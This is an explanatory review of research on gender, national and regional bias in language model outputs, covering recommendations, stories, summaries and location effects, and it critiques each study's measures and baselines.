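The observed share is the proportion of responses that include the US answer. The expected share allows for cases where the US answer happens to match the local one. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be giving the Indonesian answer. On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, while coincidence would explain 26%, for a score of 0.24. Falcon 3 scored about zero, and Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.42.

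A high score can reflect several kinds of answer, some much worse than others. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer but added the US one without being asked. For example, when someone asked in Korean for their international phone code, one model's answer was that it depended on the location, and it listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. In 8.7%, the answer was valid both in the United States and in some countries where people speak the language, such as 911 for a question in Spanish. In 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one completely, as when one model answered a question in French about when the constitution was signed with the date of the US Constitution.

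Only the last kind is plainly wrong. If a list includes the US phone code, it takes a Korean reader a few extra seconds to read, and a list may be the most honest response to an ambiguous question. Still, the extra country is so often the United States that it is a sign of bias. Post-training seems to encourage such lists. In the open models that the researchers could compare before and after post-training, the later versions listed more answers per question. The models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in US bias (correlation 0.95).

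A second score, regional bias, compares countries that share a language:

regional bias = country's observed share of matches / its expected share

A score above 1 means a country is over-represented. The expected share is what the country would get if the model picked one of the countries at random for each question and gave that country's answer. Suppose three countries share a language, and two of them use 112 for emergencies while the third uses 911. The expected shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, because the answer for either of the first two is right for both. If the model always outputs "112", the observed shares are 50%, 50% and 0%, so the scores are 1.25, 1.25 and 0.

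If the model gives both numbers, which is the most complete answer, each country gets a third of the matches. But their scores are 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67, so the third country counts as heavily over-represented. Some of these effects should cancel out over 44 questions, but countries with unusual answers will tend to score higher when models list several options.

In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Countries with more speakers generally scored higher (correlation 0.64), but a tenfold increase in speakers raised the score by only about 0.19. The number of speakers accounts for only 41% of the variation in scores between countries, so Mor-Lan and colleagues overstate its role when they call the models "demographic probability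 engines".

The direction of the bias depends on the baseline, as it did for the biographies of engineers. Apart from shared answers, this score treats each country as equally important. A country with 100 times as many speakers as one that scores 0.8 would be expected to score about 1.18, or roughly one and a half times as much, so the smaller country gets far more attention per speaker. A population baseline would make Honduras look over-represented, even though a user from Honduras who receives a Mexican answer is still badly served.

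Naming the country in the prompt didn't eliminate the US answers. Among models that then answered at least 70% of questions correctly, the more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its mistakes that were US answers. Searching the web may not solve the problem either. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that models with web search used less local and less diverse news than search engines did.

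### Foreign characters in American stories

A model can also portray Americans as solving problems and foreigners as having them. Nguyen and colleagues looked for this in 500,000 existing stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Half of the prompts were neutral, such as one about an American doctor working overtime. The rest gave one character more power than the other, such as prompts about an American doctor treating a patient or an American star student helping a struggling one.

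In the neutral stories, only 210 characters had a nationality other than American. The researchers report this as 1.8% and compare it with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad. But the 1.8% is a share of the 11,830 neutral stories that mentioned another country. The share of all 250,000 neutral stories is less than 0.1%. Neither share is really comparable with the census figure, because there is little reason to mention a doctor's birthplace in a story of under 100 words, and the count missed indirect clues such as "coming from Cairo".

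In the stories with unequal roles, the less powerful character had a foreign nationality 8,919 times and the more powerful one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. No African nationality appeared in the more powerful role. Italians made up 42% of the foreigners in that role, and nearly all of them were people of Italian descent who taught someone to cook Italian food.

The less powerful roles followed national stereotypes. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were mostly new employees learning from an American software developer (59%). Those from a group of countries that included Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria were mostly patients of an American doctor (58%). French, Italian and Japanese characters were more often friends or romantic partners. Roles varied less in the group that included India (an entropy of 2.75 bits, equivalent to about seven equally common roles) than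 in a group that included Mexico and China (4.66 bits, or about 25). But even the more varied group included a strange story in which a boy who has just moved from Mexico struggles in Spanish class until an American girl helps him.

The ratio of 61.5 to 1 is less informative than it looks. The prompts always described the powerful character as American and left the other character's nationality open, so almost any foreign character had to be the other one. The researchers were also concerned that the models might simply favor whichever country the prompt named, so in a second experiment they replaced "American" with each of 195 nationalities, including "from the United States", and had GPT-4.1 Nano write 1,500 stories for each.

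Only 172 of the 292,500 new stories had a character from another country. They included 21 of the stories from US prompts (1.4%) and 151 of the stories from all other prompts (about 0.05%), so the model was about 27 times as likely to add a foreign character when the main character was American. This supports the claim that the pattern is mainly American. It might also reflect the large number of immigrants in the United States, although stories about other countries with many immigrants didn't have nearly as many foreign characters.

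All 172 foreign characters were in the less powerful role, whichever country the prompt named. This is what one would expect if the prompt's wording decided the roles, so the experiment doesn't show that models themselves tend to put foreigners in weak roles. Prompts that left both nationalities open, or that made the struggling student American, would test this directly.

Among stories with unequal roles, GPT-4.1 Nano added foreign characters to American stories less than half as often as the older models did (1.4% against about 3.6%). The newer model or the new wording may have reduced the problem. The researchers also argue that the change of model made little difference, but they compare the 1.4% with the first experiment's 1.8%, which includes neutral stories that the second experiment left out.

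The stories in the second experiment also differed in ways that don't depend on who has power. The prompts asked for star students and software developers in every country, but phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were distinctive of stories about countries in the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly developing countries, while "final exam" and "star student" were distinctive of stories about other countries.

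## Recommended books, films, papers and experts

When someone asks a language model for ten novels, the main papers on a topic or an expert to invite to a conference, the answer should name real works and people. Researchers can therefore check it against a record of what exists, which they can't do for a fictional character, who can have any gender or nationality. If the answers are skewed, the people left out also lose attention they might have had.

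### Checking a list against a catalogue

Most audits of recommendations follow the same steps. Researchers ask a model for a list, look up each name or title in a database and discard the entries they can't find, since models often invent plausible ones. They then work out the gender or country of each remaining person and compare the totals with a reference catalogue of people the model could have named.

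Invented entries are hard to identify by checking names against a database. If a model makes up a physicist called John Smith, the name will probably match a real physicist's. Real people can also fail the check because the database spells their names differently or leaves them out.

Scholarly databases seldom record gender, so researchers usually use a program that infers it from first names and leaves unclear cases blank. The baseline share of women can then depend on whether the blanks are counted. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) used a catalogue in which 28% of the physicists had no gender label. Women were 16.9% of all the physicists but 23.6% of those with a label, so a list with 20% women would be above one baseline and below the other. If the 20% also leaves out people without a label, only the 23.6% baseline is comparable.

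### One list, two catalogues

Whether a model appears to recommend too few women can depend on which catalogue of authors its list is compared with. Suppose a field has 1,000 authors, of whom 250 are women (25%), but its 100 most-cited authors include only 15 women (15%). If a model recommends 50 real authors, ten of them women (20%), the list has too few women compared with all authors and too many compared with the most-cited ones. One list of 50 isn't enough to show bias in either direction, because its standard error is about 5.7 percentage points.

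Two common measures, diversity and parity, can rank the same lists differently. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) defines diversity as the list's entropy divided by its maximum, so it is highest when all groups have equal shares. Parity is 1 minus the total variation distance between the list and the catalogue, so it is highest when their group shares match. The table applies both measures to the invented field.

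| Women on the list | Diversity | Parity with all authors | Parity with much-cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A list with no women gets the same parity score as one that is half women when both are compared with all authors, and a higher score when they are compared with much-cited authors.

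Whether a list should match a skewed field is much the same question as whether biographies should match labour statistics, but here the answer affects real people. Matching the field gives each physicist, on average, the same chance of a mention. But a recommendation can lead to invitations, jobs and citations, so copying the field's proportions could help preserve the effects of past exclusion. The case against copying the proportions in a catalogue of much-cited authors is stronger, because citations may themselves have been given unfairly.

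### Whose name comes up

Three studies of how language models recommend scholars share the title *Whose Name Comes Up?* In the first, Barolo and colleagues (2025) asked models to name experts in physics. As Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues summarise it, the models recommended too many scholars who were male, White, senior and highly cited, and concentrated on a few parts of the world.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned that study into a benchmark called LLMScholarBench. They queried 22 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, twice a day between December 19, 2025 and January 18, 2026. The tasks included naming the top 5 or top 100 physicists, scientists from the 1950s or 2000s, and early-career or senior researchers. Nine measures covered the quality of the lists, such as how many names were real, and the makeup of the people named, such as their diversity and parity.

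Gender diversity and parity differed little between large and small models, or between models with and without a reasoning mode. Proprietary models did somewhat better on both, but the only ones tested were two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Models named different scholars at higher temperatures, but the group did not become noticeably more diverse. Repeating a request may therefore show a user new people without correcting a skew.

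The benchmark's catalogue covers authors published in American Physical Society journals since 1893, so a list of today's physicists could score lower on parity because it includes a higher share of women than the field had in the past.

The third study, by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues (May 2026), extends the audit to 43 models, including GPT-4.1, and to biology, computer science, mathematics, psychology and sociology as well as physics. The researchers told each model it was either a recruiter or a doctoral student looking for an advisor, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. They wrote the prompts in English, Spanish and German and asked for one, five or ten professors. With ten repetitions, this came to 928,800 queries, of which 86% produced usable lists.

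The prompt's location accounted for 31% of the variation in the lists' geographic diversity and 24% of the variation in their ethnic diversity, while the prompt's language and the role had almost no effect. Prompts set in Japan produced the least diverse lists by country and ethnicity, and the scholars on those lists were the most prominent. Prompts set in Germany produced the least gender-diverse lists of the five countries.

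The share of recommended scholars who worked in the stated country was about 30 percentage points lower for Ecuador than for Germany, and 18 points higher for Japan than for Germany. The study counts a foreign scholar as a factual error, although the prompt includes only the user's location and no request for a local scholar. Ecuador also has fewer professors to recommend. The result still shows that a student there is more likely to be referred to an advisor abroad.

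The ethnicity results need caution because they rely on programs that guessed ethnicity from names. When two people tried to do the same for 100 names, they agreed on only 64.

Longer lists had higher gender parity, by about 0.20 for ten names compared with one. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models chose more fairly, because one person can't match the proportions of a whole field. With one name, a model that always named a man could even score higher on this measure than one that picked people at random. In a field with 20% women, naming one man scores 0.8 and naming one woman scores 0.2, so random choice would average 0.68. With ten names, random choice would average about 0.90 and an all-male list would still score 0.8.

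Parity, like the distance it is based on, doesn't show which group a model favors. Even the models that did well on both quality and representation scored only 2.2 to 2.4 out of 4 for total parity across gender, ethnicity, publications and citations.

### Fame as a confounder

A model could recommend too few women only because it recommends famous people. In the invented field, suppose a model names 40% of the much-cited authors and 1% of the others, regardless of gender. About eight of the 49 people it names are women, or 17%, compared with 25% of the field. Fame is a confounder here, a third factor that can create a gap between two groups.

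Researchers can test for this by comparing equally prominent men and women. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for profiles of 100,000 physicists. They counted a physicist as recognised if the facts in the profile were correct. This measures whether a model can describe a physicist correctly, not whether it would recommend them, but a model is unlikely to recommend someone it has no information about.

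All three models recognised men more often than women. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for citations, number of publications and career stage, though it was narrower among the most influential physicists. The models also recognised physicists in North America, Western Europe and Oceania more often than equally prominent ones in Asia, Africa and South America. Even the part of the gender gap that fame explains may be unfair, because women may receive fewer citations than men for comparable work.

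Among physicists of similar prominence, a Wikipedia page raised the chance of recognition by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also studied 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. They estimate that the new pages raised recognition by 27 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 37). Some of that increase may come from other websites, since people often get a Wikipedia page after a prize or discovery that those sites also report.

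Wikipedia coverage probably doesn't explain the gender gap, however. Among physicists with similar records, women were about as likely as men to have a page, but the models recognised the women less often.

An author's prominence can influence a model's recommendations even when the model isn't told who the author is. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models choose posts from X (formerly Twitter). The posts came from 1,000 users who had given their gender, age and other details in a survey, so the researchers didn't have to guess them. In one condition, the models were given only the text of the posts. The users whose posts they chose still had an average of 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those whose posts they passed over, although a few very large accounts can dominate such averages.

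The chosen posts also came disproportionately from older people. All three models preferred news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by people aged 65 or over and 15% of posts by people under 25. Claude and Gemini favored posts by men, and GPT-4o Mini slightly favored posts by women. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical demographic difference shrank by about a third. A model could also favor books or papers by men if it prefers subjects that men write about more often, but this study tested only social media posts.

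### Evidence against a preference for men

Two studies of academic recommendations found no preference for men. In one of them, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), Tian, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. The gender balance of the recommended scholars was almost identical to that of a reference list. The recommendations included slightly more people from developing countries than the reference list did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

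The researchers chose the 50 entries per field in the reference list by citation count and their own judgment. Their result means that the models' recommendations were no more skewed than a list of each field's most prominent people, who were mostly men. It doesn't show how the recommendations compare with the makeup of the whole field.

The lists were also too short to reveal anything but a large bias. If a reference list of 50 had seven women and a model's list had two, the difference would not be statistically significant. Combining the four fields would make the test more sensitive. Accuracy was poor too, with precision of 20% for Claude, 15% for GPT-4o and 3% for GLM-4.

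The study's findings on citation counts depend on which papers the recommendations are compared with. Its abstract says that the models tend to recommend papers with more citations, but its results reject that hypothesis. Both can be true, because the recommended papers had fewer citations than the reference papers, which were among the most cited in their fields, but probably more than ordinary papers. The researchers also treated any paper with fewer than 100 citations as a false recommendation, so only well-known papers could count as correct.

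In *Evaluating the Gender Bias of Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production*, Hermán, Kovács and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on 497 topics, ten times each, with at least 20 references per review. They found that GPT-4o favored women in the physical, health and life sciences, where its references had a higher share of women authors than papers in the OpenAlex database with at least two citations. They found no significant difference in the social sciences.

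Women's share was higher among GPT-4o's references partly because it cited newer papers, and women write a larger share of those. More than 80% of its references were dated after 2000, compared with 60% to 65% of the catalogue. But in the physical and life sciences, women's share was higher even among papers from the same period.

Most of the references appeared to be invented. Depending on the field, 82% to 91% had no match in the catalogue. The true rate is probably lower, because a real paper with fewer than two citations would also have failed to match. The higher share of women remained when the researchers counted only the matched references.

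Even those matches could list the wrong authors, because the researchers compared titles. Hermán and colleagues write that ChatGPT "appears to replace male authors with female authors". This would give real women more recognition if ChatGPT chose different papers, but not if it put women's names on papers by men.

A more controlled test found a bias in the opposite direction. In *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku chose which references to cite from a pool with made-up author names. Made-up authors have no reputation, so fame can't explain the choices, and the pool contains every reference the models could choose. The models preferred references with male names. They also favored whichever gender was in the majority, and both tendencies grew stronger with larger pools. In a field where most authors are men, both would favor men.

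These results may be compatible. GPT-4o might choose male names more often when it picks from a given list and still produce more women's names when it writes references from memory. Most of the names in the second task probably belong to invented references, so the task is partly like writing biographies, where recent models write mostly about women. The three studies also used different fields and catalogues, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

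### Films, songs and books

Research on culture has paid more attention to the user than to the people who made the works. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave small open models from Google and Meta a catalogue of 500 films, songs or colleges and asked for the best 20 for a particular user. "Cold start" means the model knows almost nothing about that user. Because the models chose from a fixed list, the researchers could check the answers without searching all the world's films.

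When the prompt gave no details about the user, 91.3% of the films Gemma 3 12B recommended were Western, which the study defines as mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. The share was similar for an American user (94.0%) but lower for a Chinese user (48.0%) and a Japanese user (22.0%).

The 91.3% may not be strong evidence of a Western bias, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 500 films were Western. The films came from a list of the highest-rated films on IMDb, an online film database. If 90% of them were Western, choosing at random would have given almost the same result.

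The model had non-Western films to choose from. It recommended nearly 16 of them out of 20 on average to the Japanese user, so the catalogue must have contained at least that many, but it recommended fewer than two to the user without a nationality. A user described as African got 96.0% Western films. This might be because the catalogue, a list of top-rated films, contains very few from Africa, though Andre and colleagues suggest a quirk of the training data or a misunderstanding.

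For songs and colleges, the study measured how much the recommendations changed when the prompt described the user, for example by gender or nationality. With Gemma 3 4B, the lists generated with and without a description shared about 17 of 20 songs but about 12 of 20 colleges. Some of that difference may be due to chance. The comparison doesn't show whether the model favored colleges in particular countries.

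Das and Sakib (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked language models, mainly GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to recommend 25 books, songs or films for people of different genders, ages, jobs and home regions, then sorted the answers by genre. The models recommended more science fiction films for North Americans than for people from other regions, and more classical music for South Asians and Eastern Europeans.

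Their main measure is each user group's share of the recommendations in a genre. For example, of the romantic films recommended to students, 88% went to women and 12% to men. That could mean 22 films against 3, or 220 against 30, so the percentages alone don't show how common the genre was. Genre also shows little about who made a work. A model could recommend equal amounts of science fiction to everyone and still choose only American authors.

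No published audit seems to have counted the gender and nationality of the novelists whom models recommend. The method would be simple, since reference works record both for most well-known writers. The difficulty would again be choosing which catalogue to compare the recommendations with. Women are now the majority of published authors, but a much smaller share of those who wrote the older classics. A reading list with 40% women would have too few compared with today's authors and too many compared with the writers of older classics.

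## Experiments that change one detail of the prompt

If a model recommends different books to Mary and John, the cause may be their names, the wording of their requests, or both. To separate the two, researchers use matched prompts, which are identical except for one detail, such as a name, a child's gender or a location. They run each version many times and compare the averages. If the gap is too large to be chance, they can attribute it to that detail, since nothing else in the prompt differs.

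Suppose a model writes 100 bedtime stories for "my daughter" and 100 for "my son", and 30 of the stories for daughters and 50 of those for sons are about space. The gap is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 6.8 points. A gap of nearly three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, so changing "daughter" to "son" probably made the model write about space more often.

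Matched prompts measure the effect of a cue, so this experiment doesn't show how often a story for "my child" would be about space. It would also show no gap in the heroes' gender if a model made every hero a boy in both versions. Open requests for stories and biographies measure what a model writes without a cue.

The method is older than language models. Eloundou and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. But names are an imprecise tool because they can suggest race, religion and age as well as gender.

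### From reference letters to bedtime stories

An early example of gender bias in ChatGPT-style models came from reference letters, in a 2023 paper by Wan, Pu and colleagues titled "Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model". The title contrasts two qualities that psychologists call communion (warmth and concern for others) and agency (assertiveness, independence and achievement). *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of medical research, describes a similar result by Kaplan and colleagues. They found that GPT-3.5's recommendation letters used significantly more agentic words for men and described women in more communal language.

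Newer models show a milder version of this pattern in children's stories. In *Once Upon a Bias* (November 2026), Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues studied bedtime stories by 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt gave the storyteller's role, the country the family came from and the child's gender. Each model had five attempts at every combination of 35 countries, 12 storytellers and two genders, for a planned total of 67,200 stories. The researchers kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed attempts.

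They then counted the words in the stories that appear in published dictionaries of agency, communion and related traits. The table gives the number of matches per 1,000 words. The last column compares stories that share the same model, country and storyteller.

| Type of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
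| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

Career words were about twice as common in stories for sons, but there were only 320 of them in the whole collection.

These differences are too small to notice in a single story. The totals imply an average length of about 186 words, so a son's story averaged about 0.5 more agency words and 0.6 fewer communion words than a daughter's. But the pattern held for every country and every storyteller when the researchers pooled the models.

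The ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons overall. It was higher in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and significantly higher in 14. The largest difference, about 49%, was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models tested. Similar ratios could also result from different word choices. GPT-4.1 mainly used fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B mainly used more agency words.

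Word counts may not reflect how a story portrays its characters. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgments of warmth agreed fairly well with the counts of communion words (correlation 0.67). The correlation was 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability, and neither was clearly different from zero. The evidence that daughters get warmer stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that sons get bolder ones. The counts also cover every character, and the main character may not have the same gender as the child.

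The wording may have made the gender cue unusually strong. The published template reads "my [CHILD-GENDER] child", so the prompts may have contained "my female child" where a parent would write "my daughter".

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to eight languages. Three small open models (Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B) wrote about 350,000 stories for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. The prompts also varied the parent's role, nationality, religion and social class. A larger Qwen model then extracted the words that described each main character and setting.

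Both 8B models used more words about caring for others in girls' stories, in every language. Boys' stories had more words about intellect in Qwen, especially in Arabic and Russian, and more words about agency in Llama, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen also put boys in forests and by rivers more often, and girls in kitchens and gardens. The 1B model showed almost no difference on these measures, which the researchers attribute to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, not to better training.

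Llama's descriptions of boys and girls differed more in languages with grammatical gender than in languages without it, but Qwen's did not. Grammar alone could produce part of this increase if the analysis counted forms such as the Spanish "curioso" and "curiosa" as separate words. The Swahili results are less reliable than the others because only 49% of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic language check.

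The prompts for a "child" could help show whether models treat a child of unspecified gender more like a boy or a girl, but the study's main bias measures compare only boys with girls.

### Care records with the gender swapped

A biased summary of a care record could affect how much help someone receives. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for such bias using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 rewrote each description with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same age, illnesses and home. Rickman removed records where changing the gender would also change the situation, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy.

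Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. BART and T5 dated from 2019, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B from 2024. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or individual words. BART's and T5's showed some, and Gemma's showed the most.

Gemma mentioned health problems more often when the person was a man. Its summaries of men contained 15,065 terms about physical health, compared with 14,391 for women, and 3,623 about mental health, compared with 3,351. Each gender had 3,702 summaries, six for each of 617 records, so the gap in physical health was only about 0.2 terms per summary (4.1 for men and 3.9 for women). The significance test for these totals treats every term as independent, but the six summaries of each record overlap, so the test overstates the certainty of the result.

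Word choice differed more clearly. Gemma used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 uses, compared with 478 for men), often in statements that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. Summaries about women were also more likely to describe the document instead of the person, opening with lines such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs."

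This vagueness could hide important information. One summary for a man included his hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary of the same record for a woman included only a fall and "subsequent health complications". The main problem was omission, since Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses or similar medical terms in all four models' summaries.

Rickman plausibly argues that such summaries could lead care managers to underestimate women's needs, but the experiment didn't test whether managers would make different decisions after reading them. The paired examples are the clearest cases of the problem, and the average gap in health terms was small. Llama 3's good result may not apply to other tasks, since Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

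### Pronouns that change in a rewrite

A model can also add a gender that the original text didn't specify. *ProText* measures this by comparing texts with the versions that models rewrote. One hundred people from Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 short texts, mostly in the style of messages or emails. Each is about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text as journalism and again as humor.

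When the original used "he" or "she", the models gave the person the wrong gender less than 5% of the time. They made many more changes when the original used "they" or no pronoun. They tended to call nurses "she" and doctors "he". When the noun didn't suggest either gender, they added "he" more often than "she".

Some of the changes are defensible. In one text, a writer referred to "Mrs. Thompson" as "they", and GPT-4o changed the pronoun to "she" outside a quotation. The benchmark counts this as an error, but many human editors would make the same change because of the title. Titles and family terms had the highest error rates, so the overall rate depends partly on whether words like "Mrs." count as enough evidence of gender. The changes are harder to defend for nurses and doctors, whose job titles don't indicate gender.

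The models also added unstated details about couples. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". GPT-4o's version has "her husband", although the original never gives Eli's gender.

The comparison between a text and its rewrite is well controlled, but the comparison between jobs is less so. Different people wrote the texts about nurses and doctors, so those texts differ in more than the job. Swapping "nurse" and "doctor" within the same text would isolate the effect of the job.

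### Locations in unrelated answers

Chatbots may receive a user's location automatically, which helps when someone asks for an emergency number or a nearby restaurant. But the location can also influence answers to unrelated requests. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, June 2026) measured how often this happens.

The researchers put the location in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt (the hidden instructions a chatbot's operator provides), or in both. They tried 193 countries with each of 100 open-ended requests that had nothing to do with place, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." When the profile gave the location as Kiribati, for instance, Qwen 3 8B's metaphor began "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

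When the prompt gave no location, the models named the country in at most 0.04% of answers. The table shows how often they named it when the prompt included a location.

| Model | System prompt | User profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
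| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

How the location was added mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country about four times as often when the location was in the user profile as when it was in the system prompt. Using both methods together didn't always increase the rate. GPT-5-nano's figure for both methods together comes from only 5,363 of a planned 19,300 answers.

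The true rates may be higher, because the program looked only for the country's name or a longer word formed from it. It would have missed an answer to a user in Kyrgyzstan that mentioned only Bishkek. The researchers also cut every answer to 500 characters, which would have removed any later mentions. But they used a system prompt that instructed the models to "avoid being generic", which could have encouraged local references.

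The paper's headline figure, a 793-fold increase for Llama, is much less precise than it looks because the baseline was only eight answers in 19,300. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,800. The count for Llama's user-profile test also doesn't match its percentage, since 1,714 answers would be 22.3% of about 7,700, not of 19,300. The percentages in the table are a better guide to how often users would see the problem.

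Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown" and concluded that the profile format alone made Llama up to 72 times as likely to mention a location. Llama did sometimes treat the word as a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". But the program counted every answer containing "Unknown", which is also an ordinary English word, and they compared the result with the baseline for country names. A proper control would count how often "unknown" appears when the prompt contains no profile.

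Averaged over the three methods, all five models mentioned the user's country most often when the user was in Oceania, while Asia ranked last or second to last among regions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the location in the system prompt, the rate for Oceania was about 6%, or 1.62 times the world average. Two people who send the same request could therefore get different amounts of unwanted local references depending on where they live.

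### The same request for news in 18 countries

Location has a more legitimate role in news, where many users would want at least some local stories. In *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues sent the request "Give me todays news" to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. They simulated users in 18 countries with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. They sent each service three requests a day from each country for six days in February 2026, which gave 972 answers.

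The United States appeared prominently in answers for every country. The chatbots sometimes replied in the local language even though the request was in English, so the simulated location had some effect.

The researchers measured how local the news was by averaging the distance between the user and the places mentioned, then scaling it from 0 (local) to 1 (distant). France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. The researchers conclude that, for users in the Southern Hemisphere, the chatbots favor news about the Global North over local news.

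The distance score can't support that conclusion by itself, because it depends on where a country is. If every user received the same two stories, one about Berlin and one about Kyiv, a French user's news would appear far more local than an Argentine user's, although neither would have received any local news. Paris is within about 2,100 km of both cities, while Buenos Aires is more than 11,000 km from either. The share of stories about the user's own country would be a better measure, especially if compared with the same share in local newspapers or search results.

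The study also divided countries by internet access and found lower scores where access was highest. But its counts don't support a simple link between internet access and how often a country was mentioned, since India and Kenya appeared often while South Korea and the United Kingdom appeared less. The study covered only six days of news, so one major event could have changed which countries appeared.

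### Names and real conversations

OpenAI's study of user names is unusual because it used real requests. Eloundou and colleagues collected 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. They generated new answers to these prompts with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, giving the user a name typical of women or men. They then had GPT-4o judge whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful gender stereotype, without telling it which answer went with which gender.

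Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One request in a public dataset asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed cases:

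net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In this example, the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0. If women got education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a net rate of 20%.

In a random sample of real requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers to women and men. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's judgments of gender stereotypes (correlation 0.86), but that check used only 50 pairs.

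As with locations, the effect of a name depended on how the model received it. Across tasks, GPT-4o-mini's rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when it came from a profile written by the user.

These low rates are compatible with the results for bedtime stories. A difference of half a word per story can be consistent over thousands of stories, even if few pairs of stories would strike a reader as harmful stereotypes. A user's name is also a weaker cue than a direct statement of a child's gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite newer research on names, including *Presumed Cultural Identity* by Pawar and colleagues (2025), as evidence that names can influence answers even though they reveal little about what a person wants.

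Very little published research observes how chatbots treat different users in real conversations. Even OpenAI's study used only the first message of each conversation and replaced the original answers with new ones. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. The experiments on bedtime stories, rewriting, locations and news used prompts or texts written for research. Rickman used real records, but care workers had not used the summaries.

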